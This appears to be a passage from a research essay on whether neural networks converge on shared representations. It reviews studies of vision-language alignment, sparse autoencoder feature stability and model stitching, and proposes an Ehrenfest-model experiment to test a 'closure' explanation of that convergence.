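If networks tend to learn closed descriptions, two networks should end up with the same information about the past when they receive the same record, have to predict the same things and have room for the causal states. They may store this information in different neurons, because a network can rotate its activity in one layer and undo the rotation in the next without changing any prediction. Networks with different targets or too little room may learn different closed levels, as the learners that kept U and V did. Networks that receive different records should agree only about what both records reveal.

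Most of the evidence bears on these predictions only indirectly, because it comes from researchers testing other ideas, mainly with photographs and captions.

### Shared neighbours in pictures and captions

In 2024, Huh and colleagues measured agreement by counting shared neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of the ten that match. The highest score was 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so expected from two unrelated networks, but still fewer than two matching neighbours in ten. Better language models scored higher. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were also more alike.

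One of the paper's explanations resembles partition refinement. Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Adding a target in partition refinement can only split blocks, so two learners with many targets may both need a very fine partition, even if their targets differ. Huh and colleagues add that systems built for one narrow task might not converge, which we would also expect from closure.

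*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that these measurements give wider or deeper networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' whole tables of similarities between items. It gives a score of about 0.5 to two sets of pure noise with about 1,000 items and 1,000 numbers per item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances to score well by luck.

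To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, found a threshold that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescaled the scores so that this threshold became zero. If the threshold is 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

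But the nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are not very close. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and many of the remaining matches in their examples were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more items to choose from, a vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The original ten neighbours were also about 1% of the collection, so the "local" agreement that survived the correction for width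 and depth was agreement about broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from older models predicted the recent models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the recent models' average did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

The quality of the captions matters too. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision network on several sets of captions. The correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with vision was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so length alone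 does not explain the difference. Agreement with vision did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out, similarity depends on both the networks and the data they are given.

Herbst and colleagues found scores just above 0.3 between vision and language, compared with about 0.5 within either one. They used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results also concern broad categories and don't contradict the collapse at larger scales.

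Networks agree much more when they are trained on the same kind of data, as the closure account predicts. A picture and its caption both show that there is a car, but often only the picture shows the car's pose. We therefore expect networks trained on pictures and networks trained on captions to agree more about the category than the pose, and the category is also the better candidate for what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. But this agreement is weak support for closure, because almost any explanation of agreement would predict the same.

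The gap remained when Koepke and colleagues used longer captions, of up to 500 words. They compared how two networks rank the distances between pictures. Two vision networks from different families had a rank correlation of about 0.82. Between vision and language networks, the correlation peaked at 0.75 when only the three main directions of variation were kept, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Networks of the same kind agreed about the fine structure in those remaining directions, so it was not noise. Vision and language networks seem to arrange it differently, though this need not mean that they hold different information.

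### What a similarity score leaves out

If we shuffle the frames of a film and show them one at a time to two image networks, every similarity score between them stays the same, although there is no longer any motion to predict. Closure depends on the order of the frames, so these scores cannot measure it.

Two networks can agree perfectly on a feature that isn't closed. If both observe the coin chain and record only the present toss, the feature they share has a closure gap of 1 bit. Two networks can also learn closed features that are uncorrelated. In the two-molecule box, for example, one might record where the first molecule is and the other where the second is. A low agreement score doesn't even show that two networks have different partitions. With 40 molecules, one network might store the count as a number and another might give each count its own arbitrary code. They would hold exactly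 the same information, but each count would have quite different neighbours in the two networks.

Philosophical critics have raised related objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that representations of different media agree but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that networks supposedly converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, which is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* questions whether we can judge what a representation is about without considering any task. A closure test does involve a task, predicting the feature's own future, but passing the test would not establish what the feature refers to.

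### Matching features one by one

If networks agree only up to a change of coordinates, comparing their individual features should make them look less alike than they are. Experiments with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features, show how large this effect can be.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same network with the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a method of counting matches that follows theirs. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the network's activity. The method pairs the features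 of two autoencoders so that the paired directions are as similar as possible. A strict match requires a cosine above 0.7 for both directions, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

These autoencoders all described the same network, so they had the same information available, yet most of their features did not match. Researchers who compare two *different* networks this way should therefore judge the result against the match rate between autoencoders of a single network, not against 100%.

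Much of the disagreement concerns features that matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur from seed to seed carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the output. The others mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but even these lie in groups of directions that recur, and each autoencoder divides a group differently. In an artificial example where the true features were known, the autoencoders recovered the right group of directions but not the individual features. The closure account predicts this kind of agreement, but these results don't show that the recurring groups are closed.

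*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds (2026)* tests whether matched features also do the same thing, by removing each feature of a matched pair and comparing how the network's output changes. In the vision network DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Similar directions therefore don't establish that two features have the same role.

*Model stitching* compares separately trained networks without having to match their features. Researchers train a simple map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network works well, the second network can use the first one's information after a change of coordinates. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi that joined a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places, with good results. Early layers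 were easier to exchange than later ones, which fits the idea that targets matter, since later layers are closer to the task. But stitching tests only whether the information is good enough for the second network's task, so a feature's future could still depend on something that both networks have discarded.

### Known processes and different architectures

When researchers know the process that generated the data, they can compare every network with the ideal beliefs about that process. If linear regression recovers the same beliefs almost perfectly from two networks, the networks have the same predictive state up to a change of coordinates, even if their individual neurons behave differently. Ehrlich and colleagues used linear regression to recover the beliefs about both of their interacting agents, and got similar results when they swapped the agents' roles. Balcells and colleagues found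 that all six open language models they tested represented the same ideal beliefs, with varying accuracy.

All of these networks were built to predict the next symbol in a sequence, so their agreement doesn't show that any learner would find the same beliefs. Comparing transformers with recurrent networks would be a harder test. A recurrent network carries a running state from one symbol to the next, whereas a transformer has direct access to all the earlier symbols. The one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied calculated each belief afresh, but a recurrent network could arrive at the same beliefs by updating the previous one. Linear regression would find the same geometry in both, but changing a belief would change the later ones only in the recurrent network. The two would represent the same predictive state but compute it differently, so a fair comparison needs interventions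 as well as read-outs.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding that a network represents separate beliefs about two agents is therefore not evidence that the world contains two agents. Two learners that divide the same symbols into streams differently could each find a pair of agents, and the pairs might not match.

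### Agreement through shared data

A simpler explanation for all the agreement about pictures and text is that people made the data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras to record roughly what human eyes can see. A vision network and a language model both learn about cars because people photograph cars and write about them. The networks are also biased toward simple, smooth functions. On this view, a network trained on protein folding or on the large-scale structure of the universe might learn features that have no counterpart in networks trained on photographs.

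The argument also draws on physics. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, physicists have to divide the continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and the laws of motion do not fix the size of the cells. Renormalisation also requires someone to choose a scheme. Theories for different scales don't always join smoothly. Where light rays focus, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, but real light forms a pattern of fine fringes that depends on its wavelength. If physics is a patchwork of descriptions for different scales, there may be no single set of features for all learners to find.

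Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this explanation. They note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that the available hardware favours some designs over others, so networks could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that overlapping internet data should lead models to agree about broad categories.

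In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) argues the other side, again using the example of a gas, in which chaos wipes out information about everything except the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. If each collision multiplied any uncertainty about the motion a hundredfold, an error of one part in 10¹⁶ would grow to cover the whole range after eight collisions. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty, so Wentworth concludes that these three quantities are the right summary for any observer because of how the gas behaves, not how the observer's mind works.

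I find this convincing for a gas in a sealed box over long enough times. The objection about cells has little force here, because for a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't change which quantities are conserved. But the example is unusually favourable. In *Natural abstractions are observer dependent (Soto and Wentworth, 2024)*, Martín Soto asks about an observer who cares only where one particular molecule is, which can't be inferred from the pressure. Wentworth answers that, because of chaos, nobody with realistic instruments could predict the molecule's later position any better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. Soto replies that this still depends on the instruments, so an observer with different senses could need a different summary. A commenter adds that an ideal gas has only one useful level of description,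 but most real situations have many, and a learner with limited resources will pick the few that serve its goals.

For a given system, set of micro variables and time step, closure tests can show whether the energy or any other proposed summary is self-contained, and whether other summaries are too. They can also test whether closure explains the agreement we already see between networks. If it does, features that recur across networks should have smaller closure gaps than features that don't, even when both carry the same amount of information about the future. If their gaps are no smaller, shared data and shared biases become the better explanation.

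No closure test can establish that the world has one correct description. The test starts from micro variables that someone has chosen, and if those variables came from human instruments, a result that passes still depends on human choices. The test also cannot show whether a learner will pick a closed feature when one exists.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One could separate the two explanations by training very different learners on one simulated system whose closed levels are known. This resembles the test that Wentworth proposed in 2021. Knowing the closed levels, one could predict where the learners should agree.

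The Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules would be a suitable test case. The target could be whether more than half of the molecules will be in the first chamber at each of many future ticks. The target has only two values at each tick, but partition refinement splits them until all 41 possible counts are separate. A learner could therefore show that it had found the closed level by representing the count, which is not part of the target.

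One learner could see pictures of the chambers, another could hear a separate tone for each molecule, and a third could receive only the total count in the first chamber. None of these records would contain human photographs or text. The experimenter could then make half the molecules heavy. As in the two-molecule box, the total count would no longer be closed, and the smallest closed description that preserves the target would have 441 states, one for each combination of heavy and light counts.

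| Comparison | If closure explains agreement | If shared data and biases explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Different sensors, same target, identical molecules | All learners represent the count | Little agreement |
| The same, but half the molecules are heavy | Learners that observe each molecule represent two counts, and the one that receives totals departs from them | About as much agreement as before |
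| Same sensors, different targets | Learners keep different closed levels | Close agreement |
| Same sensors and targets, different architectures | Same information, perhaps in different coordinates | Less agreement when the biases differ more |

The second row is the most informative, because only closure changes while the sensors, target and architectures stay the same. To keep shared biases from producing the agreement, at least one learner should not be a neural network, such as an algorithm that groups histories directly by what follows them. The experimenter should measure agreement by predicting one learner's features from another's activity, in both directions, and compare the results with those for untrained networks. Each learner's features would also need their own closure test.

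Several studies have already done parts of this. *PhysSAE (2026)* examines networks trained to satisfy known physical equations. For each network, it compares three sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds, and their matched features have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A measure of how localised the causal effects are was nevertheless stable across separately trained networks. This comparison varies the seeds but not the sensors or the targets.

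Levy and colleagues changed which photographs were easy to predict, and their networks' features changed accordingly. Ehrlich and colleagues came closest to changing the sensor when they hid one agent's outputs, but they compared only how many dimensions the networks needed. The experiment proposed here would also have to test whether a network that sees everything shares any features with one that sees only part of it.
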